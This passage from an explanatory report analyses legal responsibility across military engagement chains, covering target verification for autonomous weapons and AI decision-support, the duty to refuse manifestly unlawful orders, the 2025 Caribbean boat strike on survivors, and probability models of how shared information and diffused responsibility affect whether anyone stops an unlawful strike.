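The four parts matter most for autonomous weapons. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, flies to an area that its operator has chosen and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of known air-defence radars and dives onto the source if they match. Before launch, the operator has decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and has set how close the match must be. But nobody has verified the radar that the Harpy will hit, because nobody knows which one it will be. Sari concludes that verification cannot be complete when a person activates such a weapon. The proportionality assessment cannot be complete either, because nobody can estimate the harm around a target or the value of destroying it without knowing which target it is.

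The ICRC disagrees. It holds that people cannot delegate the legal judgements about an attack to machines, so they must make those judgements by the time they activate the weapon. They must consider every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere it operates and for as long as it is active. Sari replies that if only people may make these judgements, and they cannot complete them before a target exists, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Neither the ICRC nor most states accept that conclusion. Sari would let a machine carry out any part of verification that it can perform to the standard the law requires of people, but would require people to do any part that they could feasibly do more reliably.

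Sari's account of the timing fits the treaty's wording, "the objectives to be attacked". But his answer to who may finish the check leaves a problem with the duty to cancel, because if only the munition detects the actual target, no person can notice an error in time. Sari describes three ways to deal with the precautions that remain after launch. The weapon can send information back to a person, which slows the attack but is the only option that gives someone a further chance to refuse. It can weigh the harm itself, though he accepts that current AI cannot do this. Or its makers can program it to break off whenever civilians or their property may be at risk, which would severely limit its use.

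### Relying on other people

No commander can check every fact personally, so lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable military commander, with ordinary training and experience, would have decided on the information reasonably available at the time. They disregard what investigators find out later. The standard allows two reasonable commanders to value a bridge differently, but sincerity alone does not meet it. The UN war crimes judges who heard the appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić applied a similar test to distinction, asking whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action.

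The standard covers how the commander obtained the information as well as how he used it. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. Quéguiner writes that verification also requires information to circulate rapidly. A commander whose staff never passed on a warning cannot simply plead ignorance if he could have improved a bad reporting system.

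Quéguiner describes a separate level of liability for each link in the chain. The intelligence service is responsible for unreliable or misleading information. The people who plan and decide do not need personal knowledge of the target, but they are responsible if they receive reliable intelligence and still decide wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. A commander may therefore reasonably rely on an up-to-date report from a dependable source if nothing else the commander knows contradicts it. For the same reason, a crew flying above cloud may rely on its briefing.

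An attacker needs more than suspicion about a target. Quéguiner criticises American attacks on Iraqi leaders in 2003, in which US forces reportedly had good evidence that some senior figure was in a building but did not know who it was. In his view, forces that aim an attack at a particular person must know that person's name and role. Under Danish doctrine, the intelligence behind a target should include several kinds of information, preferably independent of one another. Independence matters when people at different desks repeat the same claim. If a map label and an analyst's summary both come from one intercepted phone call, a commander who reads both has only one source.

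Decision-support software adds people to this chain who may never see a target file. Most writing on how to check the output of such software has concentrated on the operator who reviews it. Wolf argues that precautions must begin much earlier, and he identifies several stages at which someone can reduce the risk of mistaking a civilian for a fighter:

- People decide which groups or kinds of object are lawful targets.
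- They choose a method for sorting individuals into targets and non-targets, such as having soldiers check them in person or using a program.
- They choose the features on which the sorting will depend.
- The program or a person sorts the individuals.
- Someone finds and identifies the individual whom the forces intend to attack.

A hypothetical example shows why the earlier stages matter. Suppose a program examines 10,000 people, 200 of whom are fighters, and flags 90 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of the civilians. Its list then has 180 fighters and 196 civilians, so more than half the people on it are civilians. If the developers raise the score needed for a flag, the program might flag fewer fighters, perhaps 140, but only about 20 civilians, who would make up one-eighth of the list. An operator who opens a single file cannot see these proportions. The file may look equally convincing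 for a fighter and for a civilian, even to an operator who does not trust the program too readily.

The people who set the score have wide discretion, and their decision affects every name on the list. The British test might therefore treat them as planners, although they do not know whom the forces will attack. But if Sari is right that verification concerns the particular target, they cannot complete the check either. In response to press reports about its software, the Israeli military argued that it verifies targets as it would without AI. That answer is relevant as long as the later check uses evidence other than the program's own rating. Wolf accepts that human oversight remains essential, but argues that complying with the law may sometimes also require precautions in the system itself.

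### Two civilians become nine

Suppose the armoured vehicle beside the village school is directing an enemy artillery battery. The commander approves the strike based on an estimate that it will kill two civilians. While the fighter is on its way, an analyst watching the drone video sees a minibus stop at the school and seven people go inside. The estimate rises to nine. The fighter crew is above cloud and will release the bomb in ninety seconds.

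| Person | What they know | What they do not know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The value of destroying the vehicle, and the old estimate of two | That the estimate is now nine | Cancel the strike |
| Analyst | The new estimate of nine | How much the vehicle matters to the battle | Report the change |
| Fighter crew | The coordinates and the clearance to attack | The value of the vehicle and the new estimate | Keep the bomb on the aircraft |

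None of these people can properly judge whether the attack is still proportionate. If the battery is shelling a crowded town and the strike would stop it, a reasonable commander might go ahead despite the higher estimate. If another vehicle could take over within minutes, nine deaths would probably be excessive, and perhaps even two would be. The law sets no ratio of civilian deaths to military advantage, so the analyst cannot judge proportionality from the estimate of nine deaths alone.

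The analyst could be certain that the attack was unlawful only if nine deaths would be too many even for the most valuable vehicle that might plausibly be there. The less the analyst knows about the vehicle's importance, the higher the expected toll has to be before the illegality is apparent. On a strict reading of Article 57(2)(b), then, perhaps none of the three has a duty to stop the attack, even though together they have the facts that would show it to be unlawful. On Quéguiner's reading, the crew would have to suspend the attack and ask for confirmation, but only if someone had told them about the minibus.

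A stronger argument rests on the commander's duty to take precautions. The ICRC maintains that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information until they launch the attack, and that advance instructions alone are not sufficient. When an analyst is watching live video, it is usually feasible for the commander to ask for a last count before the crew releases the weapon. He could also order the analyst to report new arrivals and the crew to wait for final clearance. A commander who did none of these things would struggle to show that he had taken every feasible precaution.

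Reporting the civilian estimate to the commander is generally easier than explaining the military advantage to the crew. The analyst can report "nine, not two" in a second. Explaining the advantage could mean describing secret plans and the state of the wider battle, and the crew might still lack the experience to judge it. But the estimate has to reach the commander, and the commander's answer has to reach the crew, within ninety seconds. Otherwise, the crew will release the bomb on a clearance the commander gave for a different situation.

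A limit set in advance can save some of that time. US forces once used casualty cut-off values. If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than the cut-off, the commander had to get approval from someone more senior. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018. With a cut-off of five, the analyst would have known at once that the strike needed a new decision, even without knowing the vehicle's value. The cut-offs were not meant to settle whether an attack was lawful. Critics object that people may come to treat a cut-off as an acceptable level of harm, and so give little scrutiny to a strike expected to kill four civilians even when the target is trivial.

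Distinction is often easier to check from one position. Suppose the analyst sees no minibus but notices a red cross on the vehicle, which turns out to be a military ambulance. Unless the enemy is misusing it, forces may not attack it, whatever advantage the commander expects. The analyst can see that the attack must stop without knowing about the artillery battery or the wider plan. A crew with a clear view could reach the same conclusion.

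Showing that a target is lawful may take evidence from several people, although a single fact can show that it is unlawful. This applies especially to ordinary buildings, which become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. In the earlier example, the washing line at the depot was evidence that families would die in the attack, but it did not make the whole building civilian if the enemy still kept armoured vehicles at the other end. To judge whether the deaths would be excessive, someone had to know both that the families were there and how much the vehicles mattered.

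## When must a person refuse an order, and what if they see only part of the strike?

Members of the armed forces must refuse an order if they know that it is illegal, or if its illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding in their position. Lawyers call an obviously illegal order "manifestly unlawful". A person who only has doubts may ask questions but has no duty to refuse. In an engagement chain, the fact that makes an attack unlawful may be on someone else's screen, so the person who receives the order may have only doubts, or may suspect nothing.

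### The duty to refuse and the defence of superior orders

Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* explains two rules from the ICRC's study of customary law. Rule 154 requires every combatant to disobey a manifestly unlawful order when it arrives. Rule 155 applies later, at trial, if someone who carried out an unlawful order argues that only the superior should answer for it. The order does not excuse a subordinate who knew that the act was unlawful, or who should have known because it was manifestly unlawful.

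The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a similar rule in Article 33. According to the text in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, an order excuses a person only if all three of these conditions hold:

- the person had a legal obligation to obey;
- the person did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

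Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

American and Australian law use much the same test. The US Manual for Courts-Martial allows the defence unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. For war crimes, Australia's Criminal Code repeats the three conditions of Article 33, as the University of Nottingham's *Manifestly unlawful order* shows. The defendant must first point to some evidence that these conditions are met. For offences under military discipline, Australia excuses a person who "could not reasonably be expected to have known" that the order was unlawful. This wording may be stricter, because a court can reasonably expect people to find out some things that are not obvious.

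Breaching the duty to refuse does not by itself make someone guilty of a war crime. Suppose a driver obeys an order to deliver prisoners to soldiers who he knows will shoot them. He should have refused, and he cannot use the order as a defence. But to convict him of a part in the killings, a prosecutor must prove that he contributed to them with the knowledge or intent that the crime requires.

People far from the weapon may be less able to rely on superior orders than those who fire it. The ICC first ruled on Article 33, which sets out the superior-orders defence, in Al Hassan, a case arising from the armed group Ansar Dine's rule over Timbuktu. The judges held that the defence covers people who commit a crime but not those who assist or contribute to one. On that reading, a pilot charged with an unlawful attack could plead superior orders, while an analyst charged with assisting the pilot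 could not. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a German government lawyer writing in a personal capacity in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, objects that helpers face the same dilemma, and that someone arranging supplies from a distant command centre may find it even harder to tell whether the order is lawful. His objection applies to most of the people in an engagement chain. Even without the defence, a prosecutor would still have to prove their knowledge or intent. The judges also did not need to settle the point, because Al Hassan's lawyers had offered nothing to support the defence.

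### What makes an order manifestly unlawful?

The Jerusalem court that tried Adolf Eichmann wrote that the illegality of an order that must be refused flies "like a black flag" above it. A person needs to know both the rule and the facts to recognize that illegality, and in the best-known cases both were clear.

In 1921 a German court convicted members of a U-boat crew who had fired on the lifeboats of the *Llandovery Castle*, a hospital ship. The judges accepted that subordinates can normally assume an order is lawful, and that people in war often have to decide with very little information. But the rule against killing shipwrecked people was simple and universally known, and the crew knew what they were shooting at. In 1945 a British military court heard a similar case against members of another U-boat crew, which had attacked survivors of the Greek ship *Peleus* with a machine gun and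 grenades. The court's legal adviser said that no sailor can carry a library of international law, and that it might be unfair to blame subordinates if the case involved a difficult legal question. But he thought anyone could see that killing helpless people in the water was unlawful. The court sentenced the commander and two others to death.

The leading American case concerns Lieutenant William Calley, who took part in the massacre of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He argued that the army had taught him to obey and that he did not know the laws of war. The appeal court replied that a soldier is "a reasoning agent", and asked whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the order was unlawful.

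The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order. The manual does not require subordinates to screen orders for "questionable points of legality". They may presume an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary.

This approach works well when the person receiving the order can see that it would be an atrocity. An order to shoot a prisoner is plainly an order to commit a crime. But an order to fire at a set of coordinates reads the same whether an ammunition dump or a hospital stands there, so a gunner who knows the law well can still have no reason to object.

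### Three orders

In a column carried by the Deccan Herald, a former US Army lawyer imagines a platoon leader who has captured a man he believes planned a series of bombings, including one at a wedding. His company commander arrives and tells him to kill the prisoner. The lawyer concludes that the platoon leader must refuse. Intelligence staff may have information the platoon leader lacks, such as proof of the man's guilt or plans that depend on his death, but no hidden fact could make it lawful to shoot a prisoner who is under guard.

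Suppose an artillery crew receives an order to fire at a grid reference. The target file describes the building there as an ammunition store, but the enemy left a month ago and a clinic has moved in. The crew has seen neither the file nor the building. It has no duty to refuse, and it would probably commit no crime by firing. According to an ICRC teaching text, a soldier who carries out an illegal order is guilty only if he knew of the circumstances that made it illegal, or could reasonably have been expected to know. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, distinguishes orders that guide people from orders that coerce them, and finds that orders can provide a limited excuse through mistake of fact, mistake of law or duress. The gunners' mistake is one of fact, since they relied on the order for their knowledge of the target.

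If the commander took every feasible precaution and reasonably trusted the file, the order may have been lawful. A gunner who refused on a hunch might save the patients and still be guilty of disobeying a lawful order. If his own map marked a clinic at that spot, however, he would have specific knowledge that something was wrong, and the broader reading of the duty to cancel an attack would require him to stop and ask.

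In the third case, a superior tells an officer to approve a strike on a warehouse. Staff expect the blast to kill forty people in the flats next door, but this estimate is missing from the officer's summary. If someone has wrongly entered a zero, the officer is as poorly placed as the gunners to notice the problem. If the space is blank, the officer can see that nobody has supplied a figure. An order to approve the strike anyway is not obviously an order to commit a crime because, as far as the officer knows, the warehouse may be valuable enough to justify heavy losses, or there may be no civilians nearby. But the officer decides on the attack and so has a separate duty to assess the harm, which requires an estimate. The officer should therefore withhold approval until the figure arrives.

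If the officer approves the strike without asking, he has failed in his duty to take precautions. He has not necessarily committed a war crime, because a prosecutor might not be able to prove that he knew how many people would die.

### Does software create a duty to inquire?

In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Brendan Walker-Munro argues that military personnel still have a duty to disobey unlawful orders when the information behind an order comes from a machine, but that the duty takes a new form. They have to be aware that the machine could lead to an unlawful order, be willing to ask whether the order is legal, and learn how the machine interprets information and makes recommendations. How much a court can expect of them depends on their rank and experience, and on whether there is an emergency.

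He does not think that everyone must understand the system in depth. Airline passengers trust an autopilot because it is highly reliable, even if they don't know how it works. But he warns that past reliability does not guarantee future performance. Before a commander issues an order, people should be able to check the system's output against other evidence, such as ground reports or satellite pictures.

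A junior operator can do some of this by asking how old the data is, what it consists of and whether a person has confirmed it from another source. They can also learn in training how often the system is wrong. In the earlier hypothetical example, more than half of the people a program flagged were civilians. An operator who knew that would have good reason to question every file, even those that looked convincing.

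But a junior operator cannot usually send a drone to take another look, and may lack the security clearance to see the underlying intelligence. Asking a question may also achieve little, as the column in the Deccan Herald shows. Ground troops ask an F-16 pilot to bomb a farmhouse in Iraq where, they report, insurgents are hiding. The pilot has never seen the insurgents and asks whether civilians are present. The reply is that a military lawyer is in the operations centre and that the pilot is "cleared to engage". This tells the pilot that someone has approved the strike, but not who is in the house. The columnist, who often gave such approvals in Iraq, thinks the pilot should drop the bomb, because an air force cannot operate if each pilot reopens a decision that others have made in good faith.

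The pilot fulfilled a duty to inquire by asking the question, but it could protect the people in the house only if someone else had a duty to answer. Walker-Munro partly addresses this by requiring commanders to verify the machine's output before they give an order.

A duty to inquire might also make the operator's legal position worse. An Australian court that adopted it could decide that an operator who asked no questions should reasonably have known of the problem. That would be fair if a simple question would have revealed the error, but unfair to someone in the F-16 pilot's position, who would have learned nothing by asking.

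### The second strike on a boat's survivors

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. The first strike killed nine of the eleven people on board and left two men clinging to the capsized hull. Admiral Frank Bradley, who was in charge of the operation, later described to members of Congress what happened next. He and others in the command centre spent 41 minutes discussing what to do while they watched the men struggle to turn over what remained of the boat, according to Lillis, Bertrand and Britzky in *Survivors clinging to capsized boat didn't radio for backup*. Bradley consulted the military lawyer on duty, who judged that a further strike would be legal. Bradley then ordered the strike, which killed both men.

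His reason was that the wreck seemed to be floating because it still held cocaine, and that the men might have drifted to safety or been picked up, then gone on trafficking. Defence officials had earlier claimed that the men appeared to be radioing for help, but Bradley acknowledged that they were unable to. The White House maintained that the strike was self-defence and complied with the laws of armed conflict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026).

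Members of Congress who saw the video disagreed about what it showed. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said he saw two men trying to right a boat full of drugs "so they could stay in the fight", and he estimated that "several minutes" passed between the attacks, PBS reported. Representative Adam Smith, a Democrat, told CNN that the video ran for 48 minutes, which left plenty of time for a sober decision, according to The Intercept (2025). He also said the men were not signalling to anyone. Five people familiar with Bradley's briefings told The Intercept (2025) that the men must have been waving at the aircraft, either to surrender or to ask for help.

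The legal case against the strike does not depend on whether the survivors waved. Just Security's analysts argue that the United States was not in an armed conflict with any drug cartel, so the stricter rules of human rights law applied, as did the US murder statute. They add that even in a war, shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting remain protected, whether or not they might escape or be rescued. That answers Bradley's argument, which relied on what the men might do after a rescue. Cotton's account would help justify the strike only if trying to right a wrecked boat counted as fighting, and drugs in the hull do not make it so. In Vazquez and Robertson's *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip naro-boat, lawmakers say*, Todd Huntley, a former military lawyer for special operations forces, made a similar point about the supposed radio call. Calling for help might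 show that the men could still move drugs, but it would not make them combatants.

Several people might have prevented the second strike. Bradley could have withheld it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the admiral "had complete authority", as reported in Castanet's *Lawmakers hear from Navy admiral who ordered attack that killed boat strike*. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order beforehand to kill everybody, but Bradley told lawmakers that he had received no such order. Hegseth said that he left after watching the first strike and learned of the second hours later. The lawyer could not cancel the attack but could have advised that it was illegal. Others in the command centre could have objected, and whoever launched the missiles could have refused. A former official told Vazquez and Robertson that the strike disturbed some of the uniformed personnel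 who watched it live or saw the briefing slides afterwards, and that they wondered why US forces were killing stranded people who posed no threat. The official did not describe anyone raising this at the time.

The people who watched the video knew far more than the artillery crew with the wrong grid reference. They could see the survivors, they had time, and their manual used almost the same situation as its example of a clearly illegal order. The lawyer's opinion may have reassured them, but it is a weak excuse for anyone who could see the two men in the water, and a better one for a missile crew who knew only that they were to sink a wreck at a certain position. The public accounts focus on Bradley and the command centre and do not establish what the missile crew saw.

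More than one person can be guilty of the same killing. Republican Senator Thom Tillis said that if US forces had targeted survivors, anyone in the chain who was responsible and "had vision of it" should answer for it. Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal blamed Hegseth even if Hegseth had not ordered the second strike. In the *Llandovery Castle* case, the German court held the U-boat commander principally guilty but also convicted his subordinates. When it sentenced them, it took into account how hard it is to refuse a military order.

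In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review that covers whether the boat strikes followed the standard targeting procedure, but not whether they were legal. By September the campaign had killed at least 227 people in nearly 70 strikes, and the Pentagon had still not released the video of the second strike, according to Democracy Now!'s *Went to Sea and Never Came Back* (2026).

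### The dispute over telling troops to refuse

In November 2025, before the public knew about the second strike, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders, without naming any particular order. President Trump called their behaviour seditious and "punishable by DEATH". One of the six was Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. Hegseth sent him a letter of censure and began proceedings that could have reduced his rank and pension. In the letter, Hegseth also objected to Kelly's criticism of the second boat strike, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026).

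Prosecutors tried to charge the lawmakers under a law against interfering with the loyalty, morale or discipline of the armed forces, according to a Reuters source cited in ČT24's *Soudce zablokoval snahu Pentagonu degradovat Kellyho kvůli videovzkazu vojákům*. A grand jury refused to approve the charges in February 2026. Two days later, federal judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment as retaliation for constitutionally protected speech (Cole, 2026, *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly*).

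The government appealed. At the hearing in May, its lawyer conceded that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey lawful orders, but argued that he had meant to, according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said*. Cole's *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (2026) reports that two of the three judges observed that military academies teach the same rule about illegal orders. In mid-September, Leon's order remained in force and the appeal was still pending, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

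This case is about what a retired officer may say, so even a final victory for Kelly would not protect a serving sailor who refuses to fire. The video did not help such a sailor recognise an illegal order either, as the columnist in the Deccan Herald complained. He thinks the president and his most senior advisers, rather than a junior pilot, are responsible for working out whether the president may lawfully use military force against drug traffickers. The pilot is still responsible for how he carries out an attack, and may have to hold his fire if he sees children on the boat.

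### What does a refuser risk?

An article in Stars and Stripes (2026) defends the legality of orders to take part in the boat campaign. It argues that troops disobey "at their peril" because the president has determined that an armed conflict exists and they are not responsible for that decision. Just Security's analysts deny that there was an armed conflict. A sailor who agreed with them and refused to take part would be relying on a court to agree too.

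Under US military law, it is an offence to disobey a lawful order but not an unlawful one. The position of someone who has to choose is roughly as follows:

| What a court later decides about the order | If the person obeyed | If the person refused |
|---|---|---|
| It was lawful | No offence | Guilty of disobedience |
| It was unlawful, but the person did not know and it was not obvious | Excused | No offence |
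| It was unlawful, and the person knew or it was obvious | Not excused | No offence, and the person did their duty |

Under Articles 90 and 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, disobeying an order is an offence only if the order was lawful. As Just Security quotes them, the articles make no exception for a person who honestly but wrongly believed the order was unlawful. Suppose an order is not obviously unlawful, but a gunner thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it is. The law excuses him if he fires, whether or not the order was lawful, but if he refuses, he has by his own estimate a two-in-three chance of committing an offence. Obeying is therefore the safer choice for him, even though it endangers the people targeted.

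One reason for this arrangement is that commanders often have secret information that contradicts a subordinate's suspicion. But someone who refuses may be unable to get that information to prove the suspicion was right. Official legal opinions add to the imbalance because they can protect subordinates who take part, while those who refuse have no equivalent. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, for example, described the Justice Department's classified memorandum defending the boat strikes as a "golden shield" against prosecution for subordinates who stay within its guidance.

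Asking questions is less risky than refusing. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations advises personnel to ask about an order through appropriate channels and to consult the command's legal adviser. It also requires them to report violations. A person who asks before the deadline has not disobeyed anyone, and the answer may turn a suspicion into knowledge. If no answer comes in time, they must still decide whether to obey.

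## Does adding people to a chain add chances to stop a strike?

An engagement chain with many people may be likely to stop an unlawful strike even if each person is unlikely to refuse, because one refusal can be enough. Whether it is enough depends on how the steps fit together and how much people rely on one another. A small model can illustrate this, though its numbers do not come from any study of how often soldiers refuse.

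Suppose an analyst, a weapons specialist, a lawyer, a commander and a gunner must each consent before anyone fires on the building that the target file lists as an ammunition store, although a clinic has moved in. (In this model, even the lawyer has a veto.) Each would refuse with probability 0.2, independently of the others. All five consent with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the chance that someone stops the strike is about 0.67. Each additional person increases that chance by less than the one before. The second person adds 0.16, while a sixth would add less than 0.07.

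If software replaces the analyst and the weapons specialist, three people remain, and the chance that someone stops the strike falls to 1 − 0.8^3, about 0.49. This assumes that the software never halts a strike and that the remaining people behave as before. If the time saved let them look more carefully, so that each refused with probability 0.31, they would stop the strike as often as the original five.

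### Interchangeable shooters

Suppose the chain still has five steps, but three artillery batteries replace the gunner, and any of them can fire. If one refuses, the commander asks the next. The last step now stops the strike only if all three refuse, which has a probability of 0.2^3, or 0.008. Although two more crews can refuse, the overall chance of stopping the strike on the clinic falls from 0.67 to 1 − 0.8^4 × 0.992, or about 0.59. To two decimal places, that is the same as having no gunner at all.

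According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025), launching an American submarine's nuclear missiles reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. If each independently had a 0.2 probability of refusing, the probability that at least one would refuse and prevent the launch would be 0.59.

With land-based missiles, by contrast, five crews of two officers control a squadron of 50 missiles. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys to cast a vote, and two votes launch the missiles, so preventing a launch requires at least four crews to withhold their votes. Four officers could do this by refusing if each were in a different crew, but six officers in three crews could not. At a refusal rate of 0.2, a crew withholds its vote with probability 0.36, and the chance that at least four crews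 do so is only about 0.06. A single officer whose consent was required would prevent the launch with probability 0.2, and would therefore be a stronger safeguard than these ten.

*The myth of the big red button*, a US Air Force article by Wiese, explains that requiring two votes prevents a rogue crew from launching by itself and lets other crews override one that tries to block an authorised launch. If something compromised all the crews, an aircraft could launch the missiles instead, so the chance of stopping a launch at this stage may be even lower than 0.06. The Air Force also screens its missile officers, partly to remove people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered, so an organisation can deliberately reduce the refusal rate.

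Missile crews have little to base a refusal on. They compare codes to check that the order is authentic, but they don't learn why the president gave it. The officers at the command centre that receives the order are better placed to object. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told the Federation of American Scientists that if the president asked for a nuclear strike without an evident crisis, whoever took the call should ask for more information rather than say "no".

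### Five checks of one false record

The model has so far treated the five people as independent, but if they all rely on the same file, they may all be wrong together. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that someone corrects the file before the attack on the clinic, and that all five people refuse if it is corrected but none do otherwise. Each person still refuses with probability 0.2, but the chance that anyone stops the strike is now also 0.2, so five people are no more likely to stop it than one. The strike on Minab in Iran, discussed below, also involved a false record.

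In practice, people usually have some but not all of their information in common. Suppose the file contains a hint of the clinic half the time and no sign of it otherwise, and each person who sees the hint refuses with probability 0.4. Each person's overall chance of refusing is still 0.2, but the chance that at least one of five people stops the strike is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5), or about 0.46. Adding more readers of the same file can't raise that chance above 0.5. Adding one person who has a recent photograph of the building could help more than adding ten who see only the file.

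Shared information has the opposite effect on the three batteries, because all of them must refuse to stop the strike. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.008. If a warning about the clinic reaches them all over the same radio channel, they may well refuse together, and that chance could rise towards 0.2. Hearing the same warning therefore helps when everyone must refuse, although different sources are better when any one refusal is enough.

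People can also fail to make a check because they think someone else has made it. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes a case in which procedure required two pilots to each confirm the identity of some helicopters. The second pilot could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters, which did not identify them. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

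### Leaving it to someone else

Even people who know that a strike is unlawful may not refuse to take part if they expect a colleague to refuse. *Volunteer's Dilemma*, a 1985 paper by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann, describes this problem in a game of the same name and links it to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible, and to act less, when others share a task.

Suppose N people know the strike on the clinic is unlawful, and any one of them can stop it by refusing. Each would gain U if it stopped, for example by not having to live with the deaths. Anyone who refuses loses K, perhaps through damage to their career. K is less than U, so a person alone would always refuse. In a group, each would prefer someone else to refuse.

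Let q be the probability that any given person goes along with the strike. The formula follows in four steps:

1. A person who refuses stops the strike for certain and ends up with U − K.
2. A person who goes along pays nothing, but gains U only if at least one of the other N − 1 people refuses. The expected gain is U × (1 − q^(N−1)).
3. If everyone chooses at random with the same probability, the two options must be equally good, or people would switch to the better one. So U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1)), which simplifies to q^(N−1) = K/U. Each person therefore goes along with probability q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).
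4. The chance that all N people go along is q^N, or (K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

If refusing costs a quarter of what each person would gain, K/U is 0.25, and the results are as follows:

| People who could stop the strike | Chance that each one refuses | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Very many | Close to 0 | Close to 0.25 |

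If each of five people were as willing to refuse as each person in a pair is, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.001. It is 0.18 because each relies on the others to refuse. The strike is more likely to go ahead with five people than with two.

The game has other equilibria, in which one particular person refuses and the rest leave it to them. Diekmann (1993) pointed out that people usually cannot reach one of these without coordination. An armed force could coordinate people by naming someone in advance whose job is to call a halt.

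As predicted, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups. But according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments have typically not found that larger groups fail more often. The formula therefore explains why a person might hold back better than it predicts how often a whole chain will fail. It also leaves out people who refuse out of conscience, whatever their colleagues do.

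For the three interchangeable batteries, the incentives are reversed. A crew that refuses incurs K but saves the clinic only if both other crews refuse too. With K/U at 0.25, refusing is worthwhile only if there is at least a one-in-four chance that both will, so each must be at least 50 percent likely to refuse. A crew therefore has more reason to refuse if it expects the others to, and may see no point in refusing alone. In a networked chain, a crew may not even know which others could take its place.

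### More guards and less security

Security planners face a similar problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. Engineers often add spare parts so that a system keeps working if one fails, but guards, unlike spare parts, know about each other.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's account of three ways redundancy can do harm. The first is a common-mode error, a fault that makes every component fail. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777 rather than three or more. In a targeting chain, a second analyst who wrongly confirms the ammunition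 store could have a similar effect by removing doubts the lawyer and the commander would otherwise have had.

Sagan calls the second problem social shirking, in which people make less effort because they believe others will make up for it. Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, where people find a problem and keep quiet, people who shirk may never find it. An analyst who counts on the lawyer to catch mistakes may spend less time on the pictures.

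The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. Sagan's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in 1986, four senior managers at the contractor Thiokol stopped supporting a postponement after an official reminded them that the rocket joint had a backup seal. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle exploded. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch, or to rules under which the risk had come to be accepted. If Sagan is right, a commander who knows that several people will check a strike may approve one that he would have rejected if he had been deciding alone.

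In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect each other but showed how much Sagan's results depend on his assumptions. In Sagan's shirking model, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard. A larger force then did far better than the best one in Sagan's model, and it never became useless.

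The same choice matters for the five people who could stop the attack on the clinic. If each extra person reduces everyone's chance of refusing by 5 percent of its current value, the chance of stopping the strike falls from 0.67 to 0.59. A 15 percent reduction lowers it to 0.42, still about twice the chance with one person alone. But if each extra person lowers everyone's chance of refusing by four percentage points, the chance of stopping the strike falls to 0.18, slightly less than with one person alone.

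Bunn found no public data showing which curve was right for guards, but he gave a reason that adding guards might help. Some guards said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. A sensor operator might likewise find it easier to object to a strike if the analyst at the next desk looked uneasy too.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas with a computer simulation. Common-mode errors, in this case guards who worked for the terrorists, made the system backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire but left the system more vulnerable to one. Because the simulation uses assumed relationships rather than data on real guards, it shows only that these effects are possible. Still, it gives some reason to worry more about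 a shared error than about shirking.

### Mistaken refusals

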